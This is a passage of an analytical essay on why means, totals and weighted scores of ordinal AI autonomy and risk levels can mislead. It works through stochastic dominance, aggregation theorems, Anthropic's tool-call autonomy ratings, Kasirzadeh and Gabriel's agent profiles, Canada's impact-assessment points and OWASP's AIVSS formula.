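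Ordinary averaging sets f(1) and every step to 1. In year one, 60% of systems are at level 2 or above, 30% at level 3 or above, 10% at level 4 or above, and none at level 5. The mean is therefore 1 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0, or 2.0. In year two it is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10, or 2.65.

The ratings determine the share of systems at each level, but whoever numbered the levels chose the size of the steps between them. If the report gives the shares, a reader who disagrees with equal steps can substitute others and recalculate the mean. The reader can't do this from the mean alone, because many different sets of shares produce the same mean.

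### When a higher mean survives every recoding

Subtracting one mean from the other removes f(1) and leaves only the steps, each multiplied by the change in the share at or above its level. For the two years, the difference is

0.20d₂ + 0.20d₃ + 0.15d₄ + 0.10d₅.

Every coefficient is positive, and so is every step, because the levels are in order. Year two therefore has the higher mean whatever the sizes of the steps. This is a case of stochastic dominance, in which one group's share at or above each level is at least as large as another's, and larger for at least one level.

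Suppose year two had turned out differently, with shares of 50, 15, 10, 10 and 15 percent at levels 1 to 5.

| | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above | Level 5 | Mean with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Year two | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 2.65 |
| Alternative year two | 50% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 2.25 |

With the published numbers, the mean still rises, from 2.0 to 2.25. But the alternative year has a smaller share than year one at level 2 or above, and a larger share at or above each higher level. Neither year dominates the other, and the difference between the means is now

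−0.10d₂ + 0.05d₃ + 0.15d₄ + 0.15d₅.

If the last three steps are equal, the positive terms add up to 0.35 of one of those steps, so the order reverses once the first step is more than 3.5 times as large as each of the others. Someone who thinks the big change comes when an agent starts to plan work alongside its user would conclude that autonomy fell, because more systems are now below that point. Someone who cares most about agents that run unattended would conclude that it rose.

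The same reasoning applies to any two groups with different shares. If one group dominates the other, its mean is higher under every recoding. If neither dominates, each group has the larger share at or above some level, and a recoding that makes the step up to that level large enough gives that group the higher mean. The group with the higher mean therefore keeps it under every recoding if and only if it dominates the other. Kaiser and Vendrik prove the corresponding result for happiness, that renumbering the answers cannot turn a rise in the mean into a fall if and only if the shares at or below each answer all move in the same direction.

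This also explains the reversal between the two small fleets in the first section. The first fleet had agents at levels 2, 2 and 5, and the second had agents at levels 2, 3 and 3. The second has more agents at level 3 or above, but only the first has an agent at level 5, so neither dominates.

When there is no dominance, it is worth reporting how large a step would reverse the order. The figure of 3.5 assumes one large step and three equal ones, a pattern that Kaiser and Vendrik regard as irregular and implausible for happiness. They prefer to make each step the same multiple of the one before. Under that pattern, the order for the alternative year reverses if each step is less than about 0.56 times the previous one, which makes the first step at least 1.8 times the second and 5.8 times the last. An irregular pattern is easier to believe on an autonomy ladder than on a happiness scale, since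 each level changes the user's role in a different way.

Dominance shows which mean is higher but not by how much. Two gaps can still sometimes be compared. Suppose that in year three the shares at or above levels 2 to 5 are 85, 60, 35 and 20 percent. These shares rose by 20, 20, 15 and 10 percentage points from year one to year two, and by 5, 10, 10 and 10 from year two to year three. With equal steps, the mean rose by 0.65 and then by 0.35, so the first rise was almost 1.9 times as large as the second. Kaiser and Vendrik show that such a ratio always lies between the smallest and the largest of the ratios for the separate shares, which here are 1 and 4. Because the ratio is above 1 for all positive steps, the company can say that the first rise was larger, but not that it was almost twice as large.

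### Samples

A company that has rated all its systems knows the share at each level exactly, but a survey of a sample only estimates the shares, so a small crossing between two sets of shares may be due to chance. Kaiser and Vendrik give an example from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. Between 1973 and 2006, the shares of the not too happy and the very happy both tended to be smaller in years of higher income per person, and the effect on the very happy was about twice as strong. If the answers are coded 1, 2 and 3, mean happiness falls as income rises, but it rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

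But no numbering produces a statistically significant rise. Even if the upper step shrinks almost to nothing, which favours a rise as much as possible, the p-value is 0.13, meaning that data with no real link between income and happiness would show an association at least that strong about 13 times in 100. Comparing samples therefore means checking both whether some recoding reverses the order and whether the data support the reversed order or merely fail to rule it out.

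### Differences within a level

If one group of systems dominates another, the order of their means is the same whatever numbers someone assigns to the levels, but the order may differ for an underlying quantity that varies within each level.

Suppose a ladder divides systems by how long they work unattended: level 1 for less than 10 minutes, level 2 for 10 to 60 minutes, and level 3 for more than an hour. One fleet has two systems that each work for 59 minutes, so both are at level 2. Another has one system that works for 10 minutes, at level 2, and one that works for 61 minutes, at level 3. Compared with the first fleet, the second has one system at the same level and one at a higher level, yet its systems work for an average of only 35.5 minutes, compared with 59 minutes in the first.

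In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2014) make the stronger claim that the shares themselves can suggest such a reversal. In their example, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy, while the figures for group B are 15%, 30% and 55%. Group A dominates, so its mean is higher for any three numbers that increase with happiness. With 0, 1 and 2, for instance, the means are 0.65 and 0.60.

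Bond and Lang then treat the answers as bands of a continuous quantity. They assume happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, set the boundaries between the bands at 0 and 1, and fit each group's mean and spread to the share of its answers in each band. Group A now has the lower mean, −0.18 against −0.14. Its larger share in the top band requires a wider curve, and since 55% of the group must still lie below 0, widening the curve lowers the mean.

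Kaiser and Vendrik reply that this reversal is speculative, because survey data do not show how happiness varies within an answer. That is fair, and there is no particular reason to expect a bell curve on a ladder of autonomy levels. But a lack of evidence about variation within levels is not evidence that the levels are uniform. Two agents whose users are both approvers may differ greatly in how often they stop for a sign-off. The company should therefore say that its systems moved to higher levels, which the ratings establish, and not that their average autonomy rose.

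### Which summaries are always safe

Dominance can justify a comparison of means for particular data. A more general problem is to find summaries that are safe for all data, without checking the shares each time. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) survey the mathematical answer in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. They consider functions that turn the levels of a fixed number of systems into one number, and one of their results uses four conditions.

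- All the levels come from one ordinal scale, so any recoding applies to every system alike. Their numbers may lie anywhere in an open interval, such as all the real numbers, which means that recoding can also change the numbers of the lowest and highest levels.
- Recoding never changes the result of a comparison. If one set of systems has a higher summary than another, it still does after recoding, and equal summaries stay equal.
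- Raising the level of a system never lowers the summary.
- If every system is at the same level, the summary is that level.

The functions that meet these conditions are exactly those built from the levels using only minimum and maximum, which mathematicians call lattice polynomials. For three systems, one such function takes the lower of the second and third systems' levels, then returns the higher of that level and the first system's. This function treats the first system differently from the other two, which might make sense if it supervises them.

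Most summaries treat all systems alike, so that exchanging the levels of two systems makes no difference. With this extra condition, only the order statistics remain: the lowest level, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. For an odd number of systems, one of these is the median. With systems at levels a, b and c, it can be written as

max(min(a, b), min(a, c), min(b, c)).

For levels 2, 3 and 3, the three minimums are 2, 2 and 3, and the maximum of these is 3. If we also require that reversing the scale reverses the summary, the median is the only possible summary when the number of systems is odd. Another version of the theorem replaces the condition about raising a level with the assumption that the summary is continuous, and gives the same result without requiring an open interval.

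Such a summary always equals the level of one of the systems, so no function that can return 2.65 is safe for all data. The mean satisfies the last two conditions but fails the one about comparisons. Geometric means, weighted means and all other formulas whose sums or products depend on the distances between levels also fail it.

The theorem does not cover two useful summaries. One is the mode, or most common level. It stays at the same level when the levels are renumbered in the same order, but it can fall when systems become more autonomous. If three agents are at level 2 and four are at level 4, the mode is 4. If two of the four then move up to level 5, the mode drops to 2, and a company that reported only the mode would wrongly report a fall in autonomy.

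The theorem does not cover the share of systems at or above a level, for a different reason. If the cut-off is a fixed number, "the share at 4 or more" changes its meaning when someone recodes level 4 as 7. In practice the cut-off is a role, such as approver, and its number is recoded along with the others. Statements about shares therefore pass the test of meaningfulness, and a full set of shares contains everything the ladder records about the fleet except which system is at which level.

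### Anthropic's ratings of tool calls

In February 2026, Anthropic published averages on a scale without established steps. Claude had rated the autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the mean rating for each cluster of similar calls. Automated health checks had a mean of 8.0, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories had a mean of 2.9.

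Anthropic explains in a footnote that it set no rigid criteria for the individual levels and relied on Claude's general judgment of the context, so that the ratings could reflect considerations the researchers had not anticipated. It accepts that, as a result, the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting individually, and calls them "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements".

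This nearly describes an ordinal scale. A mean also requires equal steps, because the formula above adds 1 to the sum of the shares of calls at or above each level from 2 to 10, counting all nine steps the same. Without criteria for the levels, it is hard to say what a step is, let alone whether two steps are the same size. If Claude uses the middle of the scale freely but reserves 9 and 10 for rare cases, the top steps could be much larger than the others.

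How much this matters depends on the comparison. The cryptocurrency trades had a mean of 7.7, just below the health checks' mean of 8. Suppose every health check scored 8, while 30% of the trades scored 5, 40% scored 8 and 30% scored 10. These scores would produce both means. But the trades would have the higher mean if the two steps from 8 to 10 were together larger than the three steps from 5 to 8. This would happen if each of the top two steps were slightly more than 1.5 times as large as each of the three below.

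The ranking of health checks (mean 8.0) above chemical-handling calls (mean 2.9) is much safer. If the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, at least 60% of the health checks must have scored 6 or more, because even with 60% at 10 and the rest at 5, the mean only just reaches 8.0. At most 38% of the chemical-handling calls can have scored 6 or more, because 38% at 6 and the rest at 1 already gives 2.9. The median health check therefore scored at least 6 and the median chemical-handling call at most 5, and the medians stay in this order under every recoding that preserves the order of the scores.

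Even here, the means do not prove dominance. For example, 22% of the health checks could have scored 1 and the rest 10, while every chemical-handling call scored 2 or 3. The order of the means would then reverse if the step from 1 to 2 were about 24 times as large as each of the other steps. Nobody is likely to defend such a scale, so it is reasonable to accept that the health checks rank higher. The same confidence is not justified for clusters whose means differ by only a few tenths, such as those at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.7 among Anthropic's examples of high-autonomy clusters.

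The share of calls at each score would show which clusters dominate which. It would also distinguish between clusters with the same mean. A cluster with a mean of 5 could consist entirely of calls that scored 5, or half of calls that scored 1 and half of calls that scored 9. The difference matters when deciding where to put human checks, because half of the calls in the mixed cluster come from agents acting largely on their own. The share of calls at 8 or above would show this, as would a high percentile, but a median might not. In Anthropic's measurements of how long Claude Code works before stopping, the median was nearly stable while the 99.9th percentile almost doubled.

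In Anthropic's results, most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and humans were usually involved, but Anthropic similarly warns that these averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier", where autonomy and risk are high. Its chart of autonomy against risk shows each cluster as one point, at its mean autonomy and mean risk, so a few highly autonomous and risky calls in a large, ordinary cluster would not stand out. The chart omits clusters with too few calls or customers.

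Some of the study's other figures are shares, which do not depend on how levels are numbered. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures can still be wrong, as Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. They are also shares of tool calls, not agents. An agent that edits the same files hundreds of times counts hundreds of times, so software engineering makes up more of the sample than it would if each agent counted once. Publishing the share at each autonomy score would remove the assumption that the steps between scores are equal, but readers would still need to know whether the shares were of tool calls, agents or something else.

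## Combining levels from several dimensions

Some frameworks rate AI systems on several dimensions because autonomy is only one of the things people want to know about them. For example, a chess program and a household robot may both act without supervision, but only the robot can cause physical damage. Combining levels from different dimensions into a single score is even harder to justify than averaging levels on one dimension.

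### Four ladders and four systems

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Each dimension has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The "principal" in the table is whoever directs the system.

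| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | For example, constrained impact through human intermediaries | One goal, through a complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
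| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | For example, constrained impact on the physical world | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | For example, intermediate impact on the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive impact on the physical world | Generates its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

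Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the ladders to four systems. The table shows the resulting profiles, plus a column of totals, which they do not compute.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

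AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, chooses its moves without oversight but cannot affect anything outside the game. A Waymo car acts directly on the physical world, balancing safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 works across many domains but affects the world only through the people who read its answers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension to answer a different question about governance and do not propose an overall score. Autonomy bears on how closely to monitor a system, efficacy on which safety requirements it needs, goal complexity on how to verify its behaviour, and generality on whether rules should cover one sector or many. A total of 13 would not help anyone answer these questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so a profile describes a deployment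 and needs revising when the deployment changes.

Each profile is drawn as a quadrilateral, with one axis for each dimension. Comparing the areas of these shapes can mislead, because the area depends on the order of the axes. If a system's levels are 4, 2, 4 and 2 going round the chart, the area is 16, but reordering the axes so that the two 4s are next to each other makes it 18.

### The exchange rate in a sum

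Adding levels treats one step of autonomy as equal to one step of generality at every point on both scales. For example, with levels listed in the order autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, profile P is (4, 2, 2, 2), which totals 10, and profile Q is (2, 3, 3, 3), which totals 11. A system with profile P might play a family of board games and run its own tournaments, while one with profile Q might be a general assistant whose user stays ready to take over.

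Now recode the autonomy levels and leave the other three ladders alone.

| Numbers for autonomy levels 1 to 5 | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 14 | 13 |

Q has a higher total than P with the published numbers, but a lower total after either recoding. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 are plausible, because the comparison would use them if the ladder's designers had defined two more levels between the third and the fourth and none of the compared systems were at those levels.

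The last row shows why several ladders are harder to combine than one. Its autonomy levels are still equally spaced. Equal steps are enough to make means comparable on a single ladder, but not across four, because someone can double the numbers on one ladder and leave the rest unchanged. Even if all four ladders were interval scales, adding them would be like adding a temperature to a length, where the result depends on whether the length is in centimetres or inches.

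In general, P has the higher total when the two steps from level 2 to level 4 on autonomy add up to more than the steps from level 2 to level 3 on efficacy, goal complexity and generality combined. Knowing the order of the levels or the relative sizes of the steps within each ladder does not help with this comparison.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do combine two scales within one of their dimensions, efficacy. One scale rates the impact an agent can have (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive), and the other rates its environment (simulated, mediated by humans, or physical). Agents that only observe are always at level 0. For all other agents, their matrix gives the same result as numbering the impacts 1 to 3 and the environments 0 to 2, then adding. A step up in impact therefore counts the same as a step up in environment. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation is at level 3,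 and so is a robot with constrained impact on the physical world.

The matrix is easier to defend than a bare total because it shows every combination, so anyone can dispute a particular cell. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting. Adjusting them would not change the order of their four examples on efficacy, because from AlphaGo to ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude to Waymo, neither impact nor environment falls and at least one of them rises each time. But it could change the order of the robot and the agent in the simulation.

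### Hidden weights and explicit weights

The number of levels on a scale also affects how much that scale can contribute to a total. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) rates agents on five dimensions, including autonomy, with three levels on each: threshold, intermediate and advanced. If an organisation added its autonomy level, numbered 1 to 3, to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality level, numbered 0 to 5, autonomy could change the total by at most 2 points and generality by at most 5. The total would therefore give generality two and a half times the weight of autonomy without anyone having decided that it mattered that much more.

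The usual remedy is to rescale the levels of each dimension to run from 0 to 1. Both dimensions then have the same range, but one step of autonomy counts as 0.5 and one step of generality counts as 0.2. This replaces one relative weighting of the steps with another, and it assumes that going from the lowest level to the highest is as large a change in autonomy as it is in generality. Splitting a level in two would still change the scores, even though the agents would be the same.

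Dimensions can also overlap, so adding their levels can count one improvement twice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, since an agent that reasons well can overcome obstacles without help and plan longer sequences of action.

Weights cannot correct for steps of different sizes, because a weight multiplies every step on a scale by the same amount. An organisation might, for instance, multiply autonomy by 2 because it considers autonomy more important, but the steps on the autonomy scale would remain as unequal as before. If an organisation does use weights, publishing them is better than hiding them.

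Two comparisons show the limitation. P is two levels higher than Q on autonomy (4 against 2) and one level lower on every other dimension. The same differences hold between R, with profile (3, 2, 2, 2), and S, with profile (1, 3, 3, 3). If autonomy has weight w and each other dimension has weight 1, P beats Q when 4w + 6 > 2w + 9, and R beats S when 3w + 6 > w + 9. Both conditions reduce to w > 1.5, so any weight that puts P above Q also puts R above S.

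But someone may reasonably believe that the step from autonomy level 3 to level 4 is larger than the others. If the autonomy levels are numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 to reflect this, P scores higher than Q, by 12 to 11, and S scores higher than R, by 10 to 9. No choice of weights on the original level numbers gives both results.

The meaning of a weight depends on how the levels are numbered. A weight of 2 on autonomy levels numbered 1 to 5 gives the same totals as a weight of 0.2 on the same levels numbered 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The claim that autonomy counts twice as much as generality is therefore true or false only for a particular numbering of both scales.

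### Why the highest level needs a common scale

The median and the highest level are safe summaries on a single ordinal ladder, because they depend only on order. Giving each system the highest level it reaches on any dimension is less safe, because the order within each ladder doesn't establish how levels on different ladders compare. This method would give P a score of 4, for its autonomy, and Q a score of 3.

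Taking a system's highest level across dimensions requires no addition, but it does require comparing levels on different scales. Calling autonomy level 4 P's highest level assumes that it is above generality level 2, which neither scale establishes. Renumbering the generality levels 1 to 5 as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 makes P's highest number 20 and Q's 30, which reverses the ranking of P and Q. Taking the lowest level or the median across dimensions has the same problem.

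An organisation could create a common scale by defining each level by the safeguard it requires. Level 3 on every ladder might mean that a system needs continuous monitoring, and level 4 that it needs an outside audit. A system's highest level would then identify the strictest safeguard required on any dimension, and any recoding would have to apply to all the ladders alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have no such shared meaning, since level 2 means "ready to take over" on one ladder and "closely related tasks" on another.

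### Only one dimension can count

Marichal and Mesiar give a general result for ladders that people can recode separately. Under three conditions, it applies to any formula F that turns a system's levels x₁, …, xₙ into one number.

- Each dimension is an ordinal scale of its own, whose numbers may lie anywhere in some interval of the real numbers. Anyone may apply a different order-preserving recoding to each dimension.
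- As in the theorem for a single ladder, recoding never changes a comparison, and ties stay ties.
- The formula is continuous, so it has no sudden jumps.

Every such formula has the form F(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xₖ), so it depends only on dimension k. The function g is strictly increasing, strictly decreasing, or constant, in which case every system gets the same score. A formula that treats all dimensions alike must be constant.

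The idea of the proof is that a trade-off between two dimensions cannot survive stretching one of them. Consider a formula that rises with both autonomy and generality, and a system at autonomy a and generality g. Raising its autonomy to some higher value increases its score. Raising its generality very slightly, to g′, increases the score by less. Because the formula is continuous, some smaller rise in autonomy, to c, has exactly the same effect as the small rise in generality, so

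F(c, g) = F(a, g′).

Autonomy can be recoded so that a keeps its number and c receives a higher one, c′, while generality stays unchanged. The two systems had equal scores before the recoding, so they must still have equal scores, which means F(c′, g) = F(a, g′). Since F(a, g′) also equals F(c, g), F(c′, g) = F(c, g). But c′ is higher than c, so a formula that rises with autonomy must make F(c′, g) greater than F(c, g). Therefore, no formula that rises with both dimensions can meet the conditions. The full theorem also covers formulas that fall as a level rises, or that rise in some places and fall in others.

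If the interval is open, meaning it has no fixed top or bottom number, the result holds even without assuming continuity, although g may then have jumps. If the end points are fixed, a few discontinuous formulas are exceptions. One of them puts every system with a 0 on any ladder at the bottom and ranks the rest by autonomy alone.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions for a procedure that combines rankings. It must handle any coherent set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. It must also not let one voter always decide. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four conditions. If we treat dimensions as voters and systems as candidates, a formula that depends on autonomy alone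 violates the last condition.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, while Marichal and Mesiar's concerns a formula applied to numbers. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* describes a result that connects the two. When people evaluate options with numbers, conditions much like Arrow's reduce ranking two options to ranking the lists of numbers they receive, much as a score ranks two systems by their profiles.

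The economist Amartya Sen's reply to Arrow also applies here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued that a planner ranking social alternatives may need more than ordinal preferences, such as measurements of welfare that are comparable between people. For AI systems, the equivalent would be evidence of how a step on one scale compares with a step on another.

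### Ranking profiles without a score

Some pairs of systems can be ranked without an exchange rate between dimensions. As in the partial order of the AutoGen applications, one profile ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Recoding each dimension's levels separately, without changing their order, cannot affect this ranking, because the ranking only compares levels within the same dimension.

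Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system is higher than the other on at least one dimension, so neither ranks above the other. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than Waymo but lower on every other dimension.

This order also shows which comparisons of totals can be trusted, much as stochastic dominance does for means on one ladder. No order-preserving recoding of the levels can reverse the comparison for the three ranked pairs of these systems, but some recoding reverses it for each of the three pairs that cross.

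When each of two systems is higher than the other on some dimension, the order of their totals can reverse if the steps between levels differ in size, but this happens more easily for some pairs than for others. Waymo's total exceeds Claude's by 14 to 13, because Waymo is one level higher on autonomy and on efficacy and one level lower on generality. The order reverses if the step from generality 2 to 3, from driving alone to several different domains, is larger than the other two steps combined, which many people would find plausible. Waymo's total exceeds ChatGPT-3.5's by 14 to 10, and reversing that order would require the same generality step to be larger than five other steps combined.

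This caution leaves many pairs unranked, and the number grows with each new dimension. If systems were spread evenly and independently over six levels on each of four dimensions, only about 23% of pairs could be ranked. A fifth dimension would reduce this to about 13%. More pairs of real systems can be ranked when their levels tend to rise together, but a framework with many dimensions will usually leave several systems with nothing ranked above them.

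Some methods complete the ranking using order alone. One lists every complete ranking that agrees with the partial order and gives each system its average position. The four systems have five such rankings, and Claude is above Waymo in three of them, although Waymo has the higher total. No recoding can change this, but removing ChatGPT-3.5 leaves only two complete rankings, and Claude and Waymo then tie. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because each system's score depends on the other systems as well as its own profile. The method violates Arrow's condition that the order of two options should not depend on a third.

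### Named cut-offs

Suppose a regulator requires an audit for every system with "autonomy at least 4 and efficacy at least 3". Of the four systems, only Waymo qualifies. If someone renumbers the autonomy levels as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, the autonomy condition becomes "at least 6", and the rule still applies only to Waymo. The cut-off refers to a level, so renumbering changes the number in the rule but not which systems qualify. The share of systems at or above a level stays the same for the same reason.

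The rule uses two dimensions without contradicting the theorem, which concerns a fixed formula that must work for whatever numbers the levels receive. Recoding can move any level between the ends of the scale to a different number, so the formula cannot refer to a particular one. A regulator can identify that level by its definition. Marichal and Mesiar show how many more rules this allows in the simpler case of two inputs on one shared scale. On an open interval, only four formulas keep their output on that scale under every recoding: the first input, the second, the lower and the higher. On one fixed scale with k levels, there are k to the power k² possible rules for turning two levels into a third, which for six levels is about 10²⁸.

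Research on poverty offers a well-developed method of this kind. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2009) combine data on dimensions such as health and schooling, many of which are measured only on ordinal scales. They set a cut-off in each dimension, count the dimensions in which a person falls below it, and call the person poor if the count reaches a second cut-off. They point out that rescaling a dimension and its cut-off together does not change the counts, as long as the rescaling preserves order.

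For AI systems, we would count the dimensions on which a system passes a cut-off, rather than those on which it falls short. With cut-offs of 4 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, AlphaGo passes none, ChatGPT-3.5 passes one, and Claude and Waymo pass three each. A rule that requires passing at least one cut-off would cover three of the four systems, and a rule that requires passing all four would cover none. Alkire and Foster see the same difficulty with poverty. When there are many dimensions, counting people as poor if they are deprived in at least one includes most of the population, while requiring deprivation in all of them misses people who have many serious deprivations but do well in one dimension. They therefore allow the required number to be anything in between.

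Counting the cut-offs a system passes still requires a judgment about importance, because it treats passing the autonomy cut-off as equal to passing the generality cut-off. But this judgment covers only a few named events, and a regulator can state and defend it without knowing the size of any step between levels. Counting also discards detail. If level 4 already passes the autonomy cut-off, a system that rises from level 4 to level 5 keeps the same count, so a regulator who cares about that change needs a second cut-off.

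A company can also use cut-offs to describe its whole fleet, provided it applies them to each system before calculating shares. In a later working paper, Alkire, Foster and colleagues stress that separate figures for each dimension do not show who is deprived in several at once. Two companies might each report that 20% of their systems are at autonomy 4 or above and 20% are at efficacy 3 or above. These could be the same systems in one company, so that 20% need the audit, and entirely different systems in the other, so that none do.

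### Points totals

Suppose the regulator instead requires an audit for every system with a total of at least 11 points. Q needs an audit, but P, with 10 points, does not. If autonomy level 4 is then renumbered as 6, P's total rises to 12 and it needs an audit too, although nothing about P itself has changed.

The regulator cannot repair the rule by recoding the threshold, because 11 is a total that many profiles share, and recoding changes their totals by different amounts. If 11 stands for (3, 3, 3, 2), the recoded threshold is still 11, and P and Q both need audits. If it stands for (4, 3, 2, 2), the recoded threshold is 13, and neither does. Among systems above level 0 on every dimension, 80 different profiles total 11, and the rule treats them all as equivalent. They include Q, the supervised assistant, and (5, 4, 1, 1), a machine that acts on the physical world without oversight in pursuit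 of one simple goal.

Canada's federal government uses a points total to regulate its own automated decisions. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about a system's risks, for up to 169 points. The percentage of points a project scores places it at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs.

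The points come from six areas with different maximums: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. A project with every point for data and none elsewhere would score 33%, and one with every point for both impact and type of decision and none elsewhere would score 36%. Both scores fall in Level II, "moderate impact". Real projects would pick up points in other areas, but the example shows how the maximums determine how much each area counts relative to the others.

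The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat chose these values to weight each question by the risk it introduces, and it publishes the maximum for each area. A legislature may likewise decide that one step of autonomy should offset one step of generality, and a court could apply the resulting trigger without difficulty. But the order of the levels does not support that decision, so the legislature has to defend it as a policy choice. If it uses a points total, it has to defend every trade-off the total allows, whereas with named cut-offs it has to defend only the combinations the rule lists. If the audit rule misses a system at (3, 5, 5, 5) that clearly ought to be covered, the regulator can add "or efficacy 5" without changing how the rule treats any system with efficacy below 5.

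## Testing a published score: the OWASP system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that issues guidance on software security, develops the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to help organisations decide which weaknesses in their AI agents to fix first. Security teams can already use its points formula to rate agents, and OWASP publishes the rating behind every example, so anyone can recode the examples. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the latest version in early December.

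The system is based on the idea that the same flaw does more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

### How the score works

The calculation starts with the flaw's base score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for rating software flaws. The base score reflects how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, and how much damage it does to that system and to others connected to it.

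An assessor then rates the agent on ten factors. Each rating is 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has it partially and 1 if it has it fully.

| Factor | Partial (0.5) | Full (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts without approval only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts without approval in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Reads and writes within tight limits | Has broad, powerful tools |
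| Language | Natural language drives retrieval but not action | Natural-language prompts drive planning and action |
| Context | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Uses broad signals to make its own decisions |
| Non-determinism | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Leaves fragmentary logs | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
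| Identity | Switches roles in limited ways | Takes on roles freely |
| Multi-agent | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Changes its own prompts or settings | Changes its tools or control flow, or runs code it generates |

At least as written, each factor passes the check for order. On autonomy, for example, the agent needs a human's approval everywhere at the lowest level, then may act without it in sandboxes, and then in production systems too.

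The ten ratings add up to the factor sum, which can reach 10. Two formulas turn it into a score:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the exploit is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity band: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

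In OWASP's example of cascading failures, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-service agent, which passes it on and makes the agents downstream fail. The base score is 7.1, which is 2.9 below the maximum. The factor sum is 8.0, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 2.25. With no mitigation, the score is 9.35, which OWASP rounds to 9.4 and rates Critical.

The formula raises a flaw's score by a proportion of the gap between its base score and 10, so the mildest flaws receive the largest uplifts. OWASP calls agentic capabilities a "force multiplier", but the formula doesn't multiply the flaw's severity. Taken literally, it would give a flaw with no impact at all (a base score of 0) a score of 9.2 in an agent with a factor sum of 9.5.

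### A warning against averages, and an average

According to Section 3.2 of the document, "Important Statistical Caveat: Ordinal vs. Interval Scales", the distance from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in real-world impact as that from 9.0 to 10.0, and users should not average scores across findings. They should treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent, but a difference that crosses a boundary between bands, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, is still meaningful.

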